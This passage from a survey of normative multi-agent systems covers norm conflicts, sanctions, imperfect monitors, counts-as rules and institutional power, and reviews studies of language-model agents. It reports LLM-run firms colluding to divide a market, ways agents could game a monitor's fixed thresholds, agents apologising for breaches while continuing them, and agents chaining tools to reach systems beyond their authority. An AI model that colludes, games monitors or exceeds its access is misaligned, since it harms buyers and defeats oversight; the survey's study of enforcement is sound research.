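| Yes | No | The duty to send a notice |
| No | No | The duty to ship |
| No | Yes | The duty to ship and the ban on a false notice |

A seller that cannot ship can see from the last two rows that it should stay silent. The monitor should check at shipment whether a notice came first, and at the shipping deadline whether the seller sent a notice and then failed to ship. If shipment triggered the duty to send a notice beforehand, the duty would always arise too late.

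Panagiotidi's tuple handles only one such duty, through its repair condition, because an unpaid fine leads to failure and not to a further duty. Singh's 2013 scheme lets designers build longer chains, because the antecedent of one norm can refer to the violation of another, as RefundCom's does in the purchase. For example, another norm could require the marketplace to compensate the buyer if the seller violates RefundCom too. In this scheme, norms may not refer to themselves or to each other in a circle. In the approach of Fornara and colleagues, a commitment's change to "violated" could trigger another rule, but they left sanctions and repairs for later work.

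### Norms that conflict

An agent may be able to comply with two norms that appear to conflict. In an example from Viganò and colleagues, the rules of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, oblige the auctioneer either to announce a lower price or to close the auction. The auction house forbids any price below a reserve. If the price is at the reserve of 100, the auctioneer can comply with both norms by closing the auction. Without that option, it would have to break one of them.

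Other conflicts come from reading a narrow norm in isolation. Suppose an owner authorises a colleague to use an instrument in the evening, and also authorises its use in the evening or in an emergency. Using it at noon in an emergency satisfies the second authorisation but seems to violate the first. Singh resolves this by considering only the strongest norms of each type, and in this example the broader authorisation is the stronger one.

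When no reading satisfies both norms, most of these systems leave the choice to the agent. In Viganò and colleagues' model, each commitment identifies the institution that created it, and the agent decides which institution matters more to it. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) requires an agent to detect conflicts, compare the gains and losses of each outcome, and choose the most profitable. Suppose a marketplace obliges sellers to keep delivery addresses for a year, and a buyer's contract forbids keeping them after delivery. If the marketplace's penalty is 50 and the contract's is 200, the seller's agent will delete the address and pay the marketplace 50.

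In *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, Winikoff distinguishes three ways a norm may affect an agent's behaviour: the agent may take extra steps to comply, switch to another plan for the same goal, or knowingly violate the norm. *Programming norm-aware agents* describes agents that violate a norm and accept the sanction when this serves their overall interests.

This reasoning is useful to the agent's principal, but it is a poor way to settle what the rules require. The agent counts its own costs, so it will choose the more harmful breach if the penalty for it is too low. Lawyers instead use public priority rules, such as letting a specific rule override a general one. A marketplace could adopt such rules or check its rulebook for conflicts before publishing it. In 2007, Fornara and colleagues listed methods for finding conflicts in advance as an open problem.

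### Norms without a deadline

Having no deadline affects obligations and prohibitions differently. Fornara and colleagues give the content of each commitment a time interval and one of two modes. The content must be true either at some moment in the interval, which suits an obligation to act, or throughout it, which suits a prohibition. If the interval never ends, an agent can fulfil an obligation but never violate it, as with the earlier commitment to ship "at some point". The agent can violate a prohibition with a single forbidden act, but can never finish fulfilling it.

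A ban on selling stolen goods can therefore be open-ended, but a duty to refund needs a deadline. In the 2013 scheme, a norm counts as satisfied or violated only once it has ended, either through a timeout or because one of the parties or the organisation ended it. A refund duty without a timeout would stay open until somebody ended it. The timeout in Panagiotidi's tuple limits only the time for repairing a violation, so the designer has to put the original deadline into the maintenance condition, as in the shipping rule above.

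### How well language models recognise norms

In all these systems, somebody has to write each norm in a formal language. A language model might instead recognise norms from a description or a picture. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models that accept text and images. They used five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person.

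Each norm appeared in six versions of a short story. In two, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character broke it and met with no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolded the offender and rebuked other bystanders for failing to react. This version tested a metanorm, a norm about responding to violations. GPT-4o wrote the thirty stories and drew a four-panel comic strip for each. The models answered eight questions per story: two about what the norm was and whom it applied to, and six yes-or-no questions about compliance, praise, advice and punishment.

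| Model | Correct on text (%) | Correct on images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 | 76.7 |
| Average of all five models | 95.3 | 83.6 |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. Across text and images, median accuracy was 95.8 per cent on stories with simple violations and 90.6 per cent on stories where the character complied, but 75 per cent on the metanorm stories. The models often failed to notice that a character was punishing others for not punishing, an inference that takes several steps of reasoning.

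The high averages are less impressive than they look. Because of how the stories are designed, the right answer is "no" to 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about each norm, so a program that always answered "no" would score 69 per cent on them. Two of the researchers also set the correct answers, although outside evaluators who checked two of the five norms agreed with at least 95 per cent of those answers. GPT-4o might have had an advantage on pictures it had drawn, but it also did best on a set of littering strips drawn by another model.

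All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. A more important limitation is that the stories test norms such as not littering, which almost everyone knows, while a marketplace's refund rule may have unusual conditions that a model cannot guess. The test also included no permissions or institutional rules, and it measured whether the models recognised violations, not whether they would comply themselves.

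### Norms that nobody programmed

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the field's usual definition of an emerging norm does not suit language models. Under that definition, a norm has emerged once a set share of agents has adopted a behaviour through a mechanism the designer specified, such as learning or punishment. The share ranges from 35 to 100 per cent across studies. The definition works when the experimenter builds the agents, but nobody knows which mechanisms lead language models to adopt a behaviour.

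They propose three tests that require no knowledge of the agents' internals:

1. Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. Does the pattern depend, now or in the group's past, on agents rewarding or punishing one another?
3. Do similar groups settle on different patterns when the experiment is repeated?

Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names. Each agent gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The groups settled on a shared name, which varied from run to run, so the convention passes all three tests. A follow-up study by Flint and colleagues used two words at a time and simulated much larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand,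 depending on the model and the words. This result fails the third test because the models' built-in preferences determined the outcome.

The objection matters less for written rules. A marketplace's refund rule exists because the marketplace adopted it, and a monitor can check payments and shipments against it without knowing how the seller's agent works. The objection matters more for agents like Panagiotidi's, which store norms as explicit data and plan with them. A language model may recite the refund rule but have no comparable component that makes it follow the rule. Anagnou and Salge warn that such an agent may apologise for a breach and promise to change, then carry on as before. A marketplace would therefore have to check whether buyers get their money back to find out whether sellers' agents follow the rule.

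## Getting norms obeyed: blocking, monitoring and sanctions

A marketplace can get sellers to follow its refund rule in two ways. It can hold each payment in escrow and return the money itself if the seller misses the shipping deadline, or it can pass the money on, watch for missing refunds and penalise sellers that owe one. Escrow is a form of regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, while penalties leave it possible but give the seller a reason to avoid it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues write in *Regulated MAS* that Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced this distinction to the field and called the second approach regulation. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum call it enforcement in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*.

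The choice between preventing violations and allowing them to occur affects what the software has to represent. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that a system needs some logic of obligation whenever it has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is. A library whose borrowers could not keep a book too long would need only a list of books and their locations. Because borrowers do return books late, the library must be able to record both that a book ought to be back and that it is not.

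### When to block

Where blocking works, agents cannot break the norm, so nobody has to detect a breach, find the culprit or recover the money. This matters most when the harm would be irreversible or the culprit could disappear.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested blocking in a simulated mining settlement. Every action goes to a ledger, which checks it against the state of the simulated world and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason. When the researchers gave some agents false information from a source those agents trusted, the agents made roughly 900 futile attempts per run, and the ledger refused all 5,455 of them. When they replaced the original rule-based agents with a language model, the ledger again accepted no false report of completed work, but this is weaker evidence for blocking because all 2,581 of the model's reports were true.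 None of the agents looked for a way around the ledger, and the ledger always had access to the true state of the world, whereas a marketplace cannot check actions against facts it has no access to, such as the contents of a parcel.

Blocking also works only on actions that pass through the blocker's own system. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Software cannot block omissions either, such as a seller's failure to ship.

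The main argument against blocking is that designers do not foresee every case. Suppose a marketplace blocks all refunds more than thirty days after a sale, to prevent fraud. If a seller discovers after six weeks that its phone chargers catch fire, the software will block it from refunding its buyers. If the marketplace instead enforced the rule with penalties, the seller could pay the refunds and the marketplace could decide not to penalise it. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) also complain, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, that most systems of this kind severely limit agents' autonomy by constraining what they can do.

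Blocking therefore works much better for simple rules with few exceptions, such as a ban on spending the same money twice, than for rules that call for judgement. A designer can also combine blocking with monitoring by blocking an action by default, letting an agent override the block, and logging each override for somebody to review later.

### From observation to response

Enforcement takes four steps. In the case of a seller that has taken a payment and not shipped, they are:

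1. **Observe.** The marketplace collects the bank's record of the payment and the carrier's records of parcels.
2. **Match.** It compares these records with the norm, and finds that the payment started a duty to ship and that the deadline has passed without a shipment.
3. **Attribute.** It works out who is responsible for the missing shipment.
4. **Respond.** It imposes a sanction, demands compensation or accepts an excuse.

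Omissions are harder to observe than actions, because no event marks the moment when a seller fails to ship. If the carrier's scanner misses a parcel, a seller that did ship it will appear not to have done so.

To attribute a violation, the marketplace must find out whether the seller failed to hand over the parcel or the carrier lost it, and it must connect the agent responsible to somebody who will feel the sanction. Noriega and colleagues compare an agent to an accountant who prepares a business owner's official filings. The owner normally answers for the filings, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Deleting a cheating agent achieves little if its principal can register another the next day.

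Each step can fail, and the failures compound. If the marketplace detects half of all breaches and can prove who was responsible in half of those, it can penalise only one breach in four.

### How large a sanction must be

Suppose a seller gains 10 by keeping a payment, and the marketplace penalises one breach in four. A sanction of *S* then costs a cheating seller *S*/4 per breach on average, so cheating is unprofitable when *S* exceeds 40. With a sanction of 30, the seller still gains 10 − 7.50 = 2.50 per breach on average, while with a sanction of 60 it loses 5. This is the earlier condition on fines for cheating sellers, which *Institutional AI* writes as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of a sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule.

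The figure of 40 depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them can matter a great deal.

| Change to the example | Sanction needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|
| The marketplace also takes back the 10 from sellers it catches | More than 30 on top of the 10 |
| The marketplace wrongly penalises one honest seller in twenty | More than 50 |
| The seller can pay 1 to hide the breach, which cuts detection to one in ten | More than 90 |
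| The seller has only 25 to lose | None is large enough unless the marketplace catches more than two breaches in five |

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because honest sellers also expect to pay something. With a sanction of 50, honest sellers would lose 2.50 per sale on average, and those with thin margins might leave the marketplace.

The gain and the probability must also cover the same period. If the seller gains 10 in each of five rounds before the marketplace has its single one-in-four chance of catching it, the total gain is 50 and the sanction must exceed 200. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs expected gains and losses. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, likewise assume that agents can reason about sanctions, but they point out that sanctions can also compensate whoever suffered the loss, exclude a dangerous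 agent or return the system to a workable state.

### What the violator must do and what the enforcer may do

Fornara and Colombetti distinguish two kinds of sanction by who acts. An active sanction, or a-sanction, is something the violator must do to make up for the violation, such as paying a fine. A passive sanction, or p-sanction, is something other agents gain the authority to do to the violator, such as lowering its reputation score, removing its permissions or expelling it.

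The model extends the earlier approach, in which norms create commitments. Each commitment now carries both kinds of sanction. A violated commitment becomes extinguished if the violator carries out the active sanction in time, and irrecoverable otherwise. The enforcer's behaviour does not affect the commitment's state, because Fornara and Colombetti do not hold the violator responsible for what others fail to do.

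Their example is a Dutch auction. With invented figures, the rule might require the auctioneer to lower the price by 5 whenever ten seconds pass without a buyer, and give it three seconds to do so. If the auctioneer announces 100 at time 0 and nobody buys, it must announce 95 by time 13. If it stays silent, the following happens:

- The auctioneer must pay a fine within a set time, say sixty seconds. If it pays by time 73, the violation is extinguished, and otherwise it is irrecoverable.
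- The auction system gains the authority to announce 95 itself and to lower the auctioneer's reputation.

The bidders benefit more from the new price than from the fine, because it lets the auction continue.

An enforcer can have the authority to punish without having a duty to do so. It might ignore violations by its friends, so a designer can add a norm that obliges it to act. The enforcer could violate that norm too, which would require another norm and another enforcer. Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where this chain stops. For violations that must never go unpunished, they suggest giving the task to the system itself, represented as an agent that follows its specification and makes no decisions of its own. This in effect regiments the punishment, but agents can still commit the original violation.

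Under the published rules, the enforcer gains its authority as soon as an agent violates a commitment and loses it only after using it, even if the agent pays the fine. A seller that had fully compensated a buyer could therefore still lose its reputation or its place in the marketplace. This may be right for serious fraud, but for a late parcel the designer would probably want payment to end the matter.

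### What a monitor can miss

Sanctions depend on detecting violations, and much early work assumed that the system can observe everything. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) dropped this assumption in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*. They treat a norm as a set of permitted histories, where a history is everything that happens in one run of the system. A monitor usually cannot determine exactly which history has occurred, only which ones fit its observations. It reports a violation if all of those histories break the norm, and compliance if all of them respect it. If only some break the norm, the monitor cannot determine whether a violation has occurred.

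One of their abstract examples applies to the purchase. Suppose a seller must either ship the goods or refund the money, but not both. The carrier's records show only whether the seller shipped the goods, and the bank's show only whether the seller refunded the money.

| What the seller does | Does it comply? | Carrier's records alone | Bank's records alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
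| Ships | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Compliance |
| Refunds | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Compliance |
| Ships and refunds | No | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Violation |
| Does neither | No | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Violation |

If the carrier has a record of the shipment, the seller may have complied or may have sent a refund as well. If the carrier has no record, the seller may have complied by refunding the money or may have done nothing. Neither the carrier's records nor the bank's are enough to show whether the seller obeyed this norm, but together they are. The marketplace's method of combining them also matters. An alert that shows only whether the seller both shipped and refunded would not distinguish a seller that did nothing from one that complied.

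Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. A monitor that sees only the carrier's records is sound, but only because it never reports a violation. Each additional yes-or-no observation can at most double the number of groups into which a monitor sorts histories. Checking whether a given set of monitors is enough for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

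All the monitors that Bulling and colleagues build from such observations are sound, because the observations are always true. Real sensors make mistakes, and a noisy camera may record something that never happened. Bulling and colleagues left that problem for later work.

Sanctions can deter violations even when monitoring is incomplete. A marketplace might compare the carrier's and the bank's records for only one order in four, chosen at random. It would miss three-quarters of the violations, but a sanction above 40 would still deter a breach worth 10. This works only if sellers cannot predict which orders the marketplace will check.

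### Changing the rule to fit the monitor

When better monitoring is too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a road with a limit of 60 mph, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera can detect that a car is going faster than 70, but cannot distinguish 60 from 70. It can therefore show that a car at 80 has broken the limit, but not whether a slower car has.

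Alechina and colleagues replace the norm with one that the camera can check completely, forbidding only speeds above 70. Nobody who obeys the original limit is fined, but drivers who break it by going 70 aren't fined either. They call such a replacement optimal if no other norm that the monitor can fully check would catch more violations without ever punishing a compliant driver.

They also give a general method for norms that have a starting condition, a required or forbidden state and a deadline. For an obligation, the method does the following:

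- It replaces the starting condition and the deadline with checkable conditions that guarantee the originals, so that the duty never starts or falls due too early.
- It replaces the required state with a checkable condition that the original guarantees, so that anyone who does what the norm requires also passes the check.

For example, a university may require lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work. A lecturer can therefore pass the check by pasting in the same paragraph for every student.

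Alechina and colleagues argue that agents should know which norms are in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. This is fair to the agents, but it also tells drivers that they can do 70 without being fined. A designer could keep the original limit and fine drivers on doubtful evidence, but this would mean fining some innocent drivers. A marketplace that checks only the weight of parcels faces the same choice, since a brick can weigh as much as a camera.

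### A market in which two firms collude

The most direct experimental test of these ideas with language models is in the January 2026 paper *Institutional AI*, which studied collusion between two firms run by language-model agents. The firms compete in a Cournot market, a standard economic model. In each round, both firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

The researchers based their market on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), whose costs and prices make collusion profitable. There are two products, and each firm can make up to 100 units per round. One firm makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If the two firms together make *Q* units of a product, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. Economists compare the firms' behaviour with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing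 only its own output.

| | Each firm's output per round | Price of each product | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot–Nash equilibrium | 46.7 of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other | $63.30 | $1,444 |
| Divided market | 60 of its cheaper product only | $70 | $1,800 |

If each firm keeps to its cheaper product, both earn about $356 more per round and buyers pay more. Either firm could gain another $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of the other's product. This division of the market therefore lasts only if each firm expects to lose more later by breaking it than it gains now. The firms in the experiment could not send each other messages, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices, profits and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

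The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one has all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. The researchers compared both with their equilibrium values and assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). On the figures above, a run reaches tier 4 if a firm puts more than about 84 per cent of its output into one product.

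### No rules, written rules and enforced rules

The experiment compared three regimes. Under the first, the firms had no rules on competition. Under the second, called Constitutional, each firm's prompt contained a ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. The prompt also included a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored the ban.

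The third regime, called Institutional, enforced its rules through a governance graph, a public file that lists a firm's possible standings and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and then suspended, with routes back to good standing. Two programs, neither of which uses a language model, apply the graph. The Oracle checks public market data for suspicious patterns, such as high concentration or firms that change their output in step. The Controller applies the consequences and records them in a log that nobody can alter.

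A warning costs the firm nothing. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm cannot produce anything for several rounds. Two clean rounds earn a credit that can reduce a later penalty. On Lin and colleagues' figures, the lowest fine would take $630 from a firm in a divided market. Since dividing the market is worth $356 per round, this fine deters the firm only if it pays in more than about 56 per cent of rounds. The highest fine deters the firm if it pays in more than about one round in five.

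The Controller did not change firms' chosen quantities, except by suspending a firm. At the start of each round, each firm received a notice giving its own and the other firm's standing, the kinds of behaviour being monitored and advice on how to recover.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six pairings used the same model for both firms, and the other three used two different models. Each pairing completed 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

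| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs without rules to 5 with enforcement. The mean tier fell in all six pairings, and mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs with the same model. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It refused 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. The first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, so the firms had early evidence that the threats were real.

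### What the written ban shows

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion, and its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini firms. A marketplace operator who does not know which models the sellers use could not predict the effect of such a ban.

The companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, argues that capable agents may treat written instructions as non-binding when these conflict with their goals. The result is consistent with this, but the ban was also a poor instruction because its text told each firm both not to specialise and to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. A model that divided the market may have resolved this contradiction in favour of profit instead of deciding to disobey.

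The comparison also changes two things at once. Firms under the enforced rules faced penalties and received a new notice every round advising them to diversify across products. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

### Why the result may not carry over

The Oracle punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored the outcome with the same two measures, so the score can easily improve without any benefit to buyers. Suppose, using Lin and colleagues' figures, that each firm makes 30 units of each product. Total output of each product is then 60 and the price is $70, the same as in the divided market. Each firm earns $1,500, more than the $1,444 it would earn in equilibrium. Yet the run would score 0 for collusion, because the market shares are equal and neither firm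 specialises. The Oracle also checked for firms whose quantities stayed too similar, and might have caught this pattern, but the score would not have shown it.

Profits fell by 16 per cent under the enforced rules, but the researchers attribute the fall partly to the fines. Prices or total output would have been better evidence of whether buyers paid less. The researchers also acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

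They also tuned the size of the fines and other settings in the same kind of market before the main experiment. The final runs were new, so the tuning does not invalidate the comparison, but the same settings might do worse in a market with three firms or one where firms can message each other. The experiment used small, fast models from 2025. Stronger models might respond better to a written ban, or find more ways around an enforced one.

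Above all, the market made enforcement unusually easy. The Oracle saw every unit each firm produced, firms could not leave and return under new names, and the Controller deducted fines directly from their profits. The marketplace in the purchase has none of these advantages. It depends on the carrier for evidence of shipment, it may not know who is behind a new seller's account, and it can collect a fine only if the seller still has money it can take.

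## Institutional facts and the power to create them

When the Controller in the Cournot experiment takes $630 from a firm's profit, the deduction is a fine only because the market's rules make it one. If a rival's agent took the same sum, it would be theft, even though the entries in the accounts might look identical. John Searle calls such facts institutional. Fines, bids, payments and sales exist only because an institution does, whereas a brute fact, such as a raised hand or a parcel on a doorstep, needs no institution.

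Searle also distinguishes two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern conduct that could exist without them, as driving could exist without a rule about which side of the road to use. Constitutive rules create the conduct they govern. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could give checkmate. Searle expresses constitutive rules as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, an entry in the bank's ledger (X) could count as a payment (Y) in the marketplace (C).

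The formula leaves out what follows from Y. The philosopher Frank Hindriks therefore adds a third term, Z, for the practical consequences, as Sileno, Boer and van Engers explain in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*. In this example, Z is the seller's duty to ship. If no other rule mentioned payment, it would make no difference what counted as a payment.

Failing to meet each kind of rule has a different result. A seller that ships late breaks a regulative rule and may owe a refund. A buyer that sends money to the wrong account has not paid, but it has not broken the rule about what counts as payment.

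### The counts-as conditional

Jones and Sergot published an influential formal account of these rules in 1996. They write *A* ⇒ₛ *B* to mean that *A* counts as *B* in the institution *s*, so that *A* is enough to guarantee that the institution creates *B*. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, list three principles that govern this connective:

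- If *A* counts as *B* and also counts as *C*, then *A* counts as *B* and *C* together. The fall of an auctioneer's hammer can both end the bidding and sell the lot.
- If *A* counts as *B* and *C* counts as *B*, then "*A* or *C*" counts as *B*. An auction that accepts either a raised hand or a nod does not need to know which one it was.
- Counts-as rules can form a chain, so when *A* counts as *B*, it also counts as whatever *B* counts as. If a raised hand counts as a bid, and a bid counts as accepting the auction's terms, then a raised hand counts as accepting them.

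A separate operator, Dₛ, marks what the institution recognises. Under the schema (*A* ⇒ₛ *B*) → Dₛ(*A* → *B*), if *A* counts as *B* in the institution, the institution recognises that *A* implies *B*. For example, if a raised hand counts as a bid and the auction recognises that Ann raised her hand, it must also recognise that she made a bid. If the auctioneer never saw her hand, the rule does not yield a bid.

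Institutional power is an agent's capacity to create an institutional fact by performing a recognised act. In Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Eᵢ*A* means that agent *i* brings about *A*, and Eᵢ*A* ⇒ₛ Eᵢ*B* means that agent *i* has the power to bring about *B* by bringing about *A*. An auctioneer, for example, can sell a lot by bringing down the hammer, but a bidder cannot. One agent's act can also count as another's. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, one person makes a contract in a second person's name, and it has the same effects as if the second person had made it. A rule of this kind lets a software agent bind the buyer it acts for.

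### Why ordinary implication will not do

Like the "if" in a commitment, counts-as is stronger than the "if" of elementary logic. In elementary logic, whistling implies a bid at any auction where nobody ever whistles, even if no rule makes a whistle count as a bid.

Ordinary implication also lets one weaken the conclusion. If a registrar's words imply that a couple are married, they also imply that either the couple are married or Richard Nixon is impeached. Jones and Sergot thought it bizarre to say that the words count as a means of bringing about this either-or condition, and they designed their connective to prevent the inference.

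Adding a condition also causes a problem. If *A* implies *B*, then *A* together with anything else still implies *B*, but a bidder who raises a hand to scratch their head has not made a bid. The connective ⇒ₛ does not itself allow the extra condition to be added, but Dₛ does. From Dₛ(hand → bid) it follows that Dₛ(hand and scratching → bid), so an auction that recognises both the hand and the scratching must still recognise a bid. Boella and van der Torre report this criticism, which Jonathan Gelati and colleagues made in 2002.

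To write the exception into the rule itself, a designer would have to foresee every exception. Governatori and Rotolo instead use defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a contrary rule defeats it. The auction could have the rule "a raised hand counts as a bid once the auction has begun" and a second rule that blocks this conclusion when the person is scratching their head. If both apply, the program infers a bid only if another rule supporting a bid outranks the second. Designers can therefore add exceptions later without rewriting the original rule.

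### Beliefs, categories and events

Boella and van der Torre model a normative system as an agent. The regulative rules are its goals, and the constitutive rules are its beliefs. A fact *p* counts as *q* in context *C* if the system believes that *q* follows from *p* and *C*. These "beliefs" exist only through the participants' collective acceptance, so they are public, and the metaphor does not bring back the problem of beliefs that nobody can check.

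In Boella and van der Torre's example, the system believes that a fenced field is property, and it has the goal that nobody trespasses on property. Under a higher-priority belief, fields near a river are not property even if they are fenced. The system could do without the word "property" by using one rule that forbids people to enter fenced fields and another that permits them to enter those near a river. Boella and van der Torre show that both versions produce the same violations in the same situations.

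That equivalence depends on having only one rule about property. If a second rule let owners sell their property, nobody could sell a riverside field in the version where such fields don't count as property. A designer who wants owners to keep these fields but walkers to be allowed in needs a rule that permits entry, not an exception to what counts as property.

In *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum start from the idea that counts-as statements classify things. They distinguish three readings of these statements, from classification within a context to constitutive rules in the full sense. Grossi's standard example is a park that does not admit vehicles. If the park's rules classify conveyances for people or goods as vehicles, and bicycles are such conveyances, then bicycles count as vehicles there and are not allowed in.

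The two approaches disagree about whether something counts as itself. In Grossi's approach it does, since every vehicle is trivially a vehicle. Boella and van der Torre reject this because they use counts-as to go from brute facts to institutional ones, so a fence, which is not a legal category, does not count as a fence.

For software, it matters more whether a rule describes a state or an event. Sileno and colleagues point out that "bikes count as vehicles" involves no change, whereas raising a hand at an auction creates a bid. The bid remains after the hand goes down. A program that only classified the current situation would then lose the bid, so software needs a record of events as well as a list of categories. Sileno and colleagues combine the two in an extended Petri net, a diagram in which events consume and produce tokens that represent local conditions.

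### Able, permitted and empowered

"Can the broker sell the goods?" may be a question about ability, permission or power. The broker is able to sell if it can carry out the physical steps, such as handing over the goods and taking the money. It has permission if no rule forbids the sale. It has power if carrying out those steps creates a valid sale.

Suppose an owner leaves goods with a broker, who may sell them on the owner's behalf. The owner privately orders the broker not to accept less than 100. Permission and power can then combine in four ways.

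| Permission | Power | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The broker sells for 110 | The sale stands, and nobody has broken a rule |
| No | Yes | The broker sells for 90 | The sale stands, but the broker has violated its orders |
| Yes | No | The owner lets an assistant sign a sale, but the marketplace accepts only a registered broker's signature | There is no sale and no violation |
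| No | No | The owner dismisses the broker and tells it to stop, but it signs another sale | There is no sale, and the broker has violated its orders |

Treating the forbidden sale as valid protects the buyer, who could not have known about the private order. The owner must hand over the goods for 90 and can claim the missing 10 from the broker. The designer could instead make the minimum price a limit on the broker's power. A sale at 90 would then be void, and a buyer who had already paid would have to recover the money. That rule is fair only if buyers can look up the limit before they pay. The choice between restricting permission and restricting power therefore helps determine who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

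When a signature is permitted but void, nobody has broken a rule, so a monitor that looks only for violations will not raise an alarm. The buyer may still think it owns the goods, so the marketplace should tell both sides that the signature had no effect.

A system that represents only permissions and duties cannot describe either of these mixed cases, because it has to treat the sale at 90 as wholly acceptable or wholly invalid. Artikis and Sergot hold that a specification for an open system must include institutional power alongside permission and obligation. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* that many computational frameworks have still concentrated on duties and permissions.

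### When ability and power come apart

Marino and colleagues study ability with a similar broker. Their example comes from a reported dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection that its owner had entrusted to a shop franchise, which later changed hands. In their simplified version, the owner's instruction to sell gives the broker a duty to do so. If the broker becomes insolvent, it loses its power to sell, and its creditor gains the power to seize the goods. The table shows the broker's position after the owner's instruction.

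| What happens next | Able to sell? | Power to sell? | Duty to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker sells the goods | No | Yes | No |
| The broker becomes insolvent | Yes | No | Yes |
| The broker becomes insolvent and the creditor seizes the goods | No | No | Yes |

In each row, the broker's powers or duties do not match what it can do. After the sale, it has a power to sell that it cannot use because the goods have gone. After the insolvency, it holds the goods and can still sell them, although it lacks the power to do so. After the seizure, it has a duty that it cannot fulfil. The insolvent broker also has a duty to sell goods that it has no power to sell, a conflict that Marino and colleagues' tests do not check for. All of these problems are present in the design, even if no agent misbehaves.

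Marino and colleagues represent the physical process as a Petri net and the powers and duties as a separate list that events update. A program can then examine every reachable combination, as long as the number of combinations is finite. They prove that the two kinds of mismatch need different repairs if the designer only removes things:

- An outdated power or duty needs a change to the rules. For example, a new rule could end the broker's power when the goods are sold.
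- An ability without a power needs a change to the process, such as taking away the broker's access to the goods when it becomes insolvent.

The proof rests on the observation that changing the list of powers and duties does not change what anyone can physically do. If a marketplace cancels a broker's mandate but leaves its password working, the broker can still log in. Marino and colleagues relate this to AI agents, which may chain authorised tools to reach systems their designers never meant to open to them. They cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

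Their standard is stricter than some systems need because it treats every ability without a matching power as a defect. A marketplace, for example, can let unregistered agents send bids and then ignore the bids. Ability without power is dangerous when declaring the act invalid cannot undo its effects, as when the broker hands the goods to a buyer who disappears. The model also does not determine whether a sale without power is valid, so the designer still has to decide who owns the goods afterwards.

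### Doubts about constitutive rules

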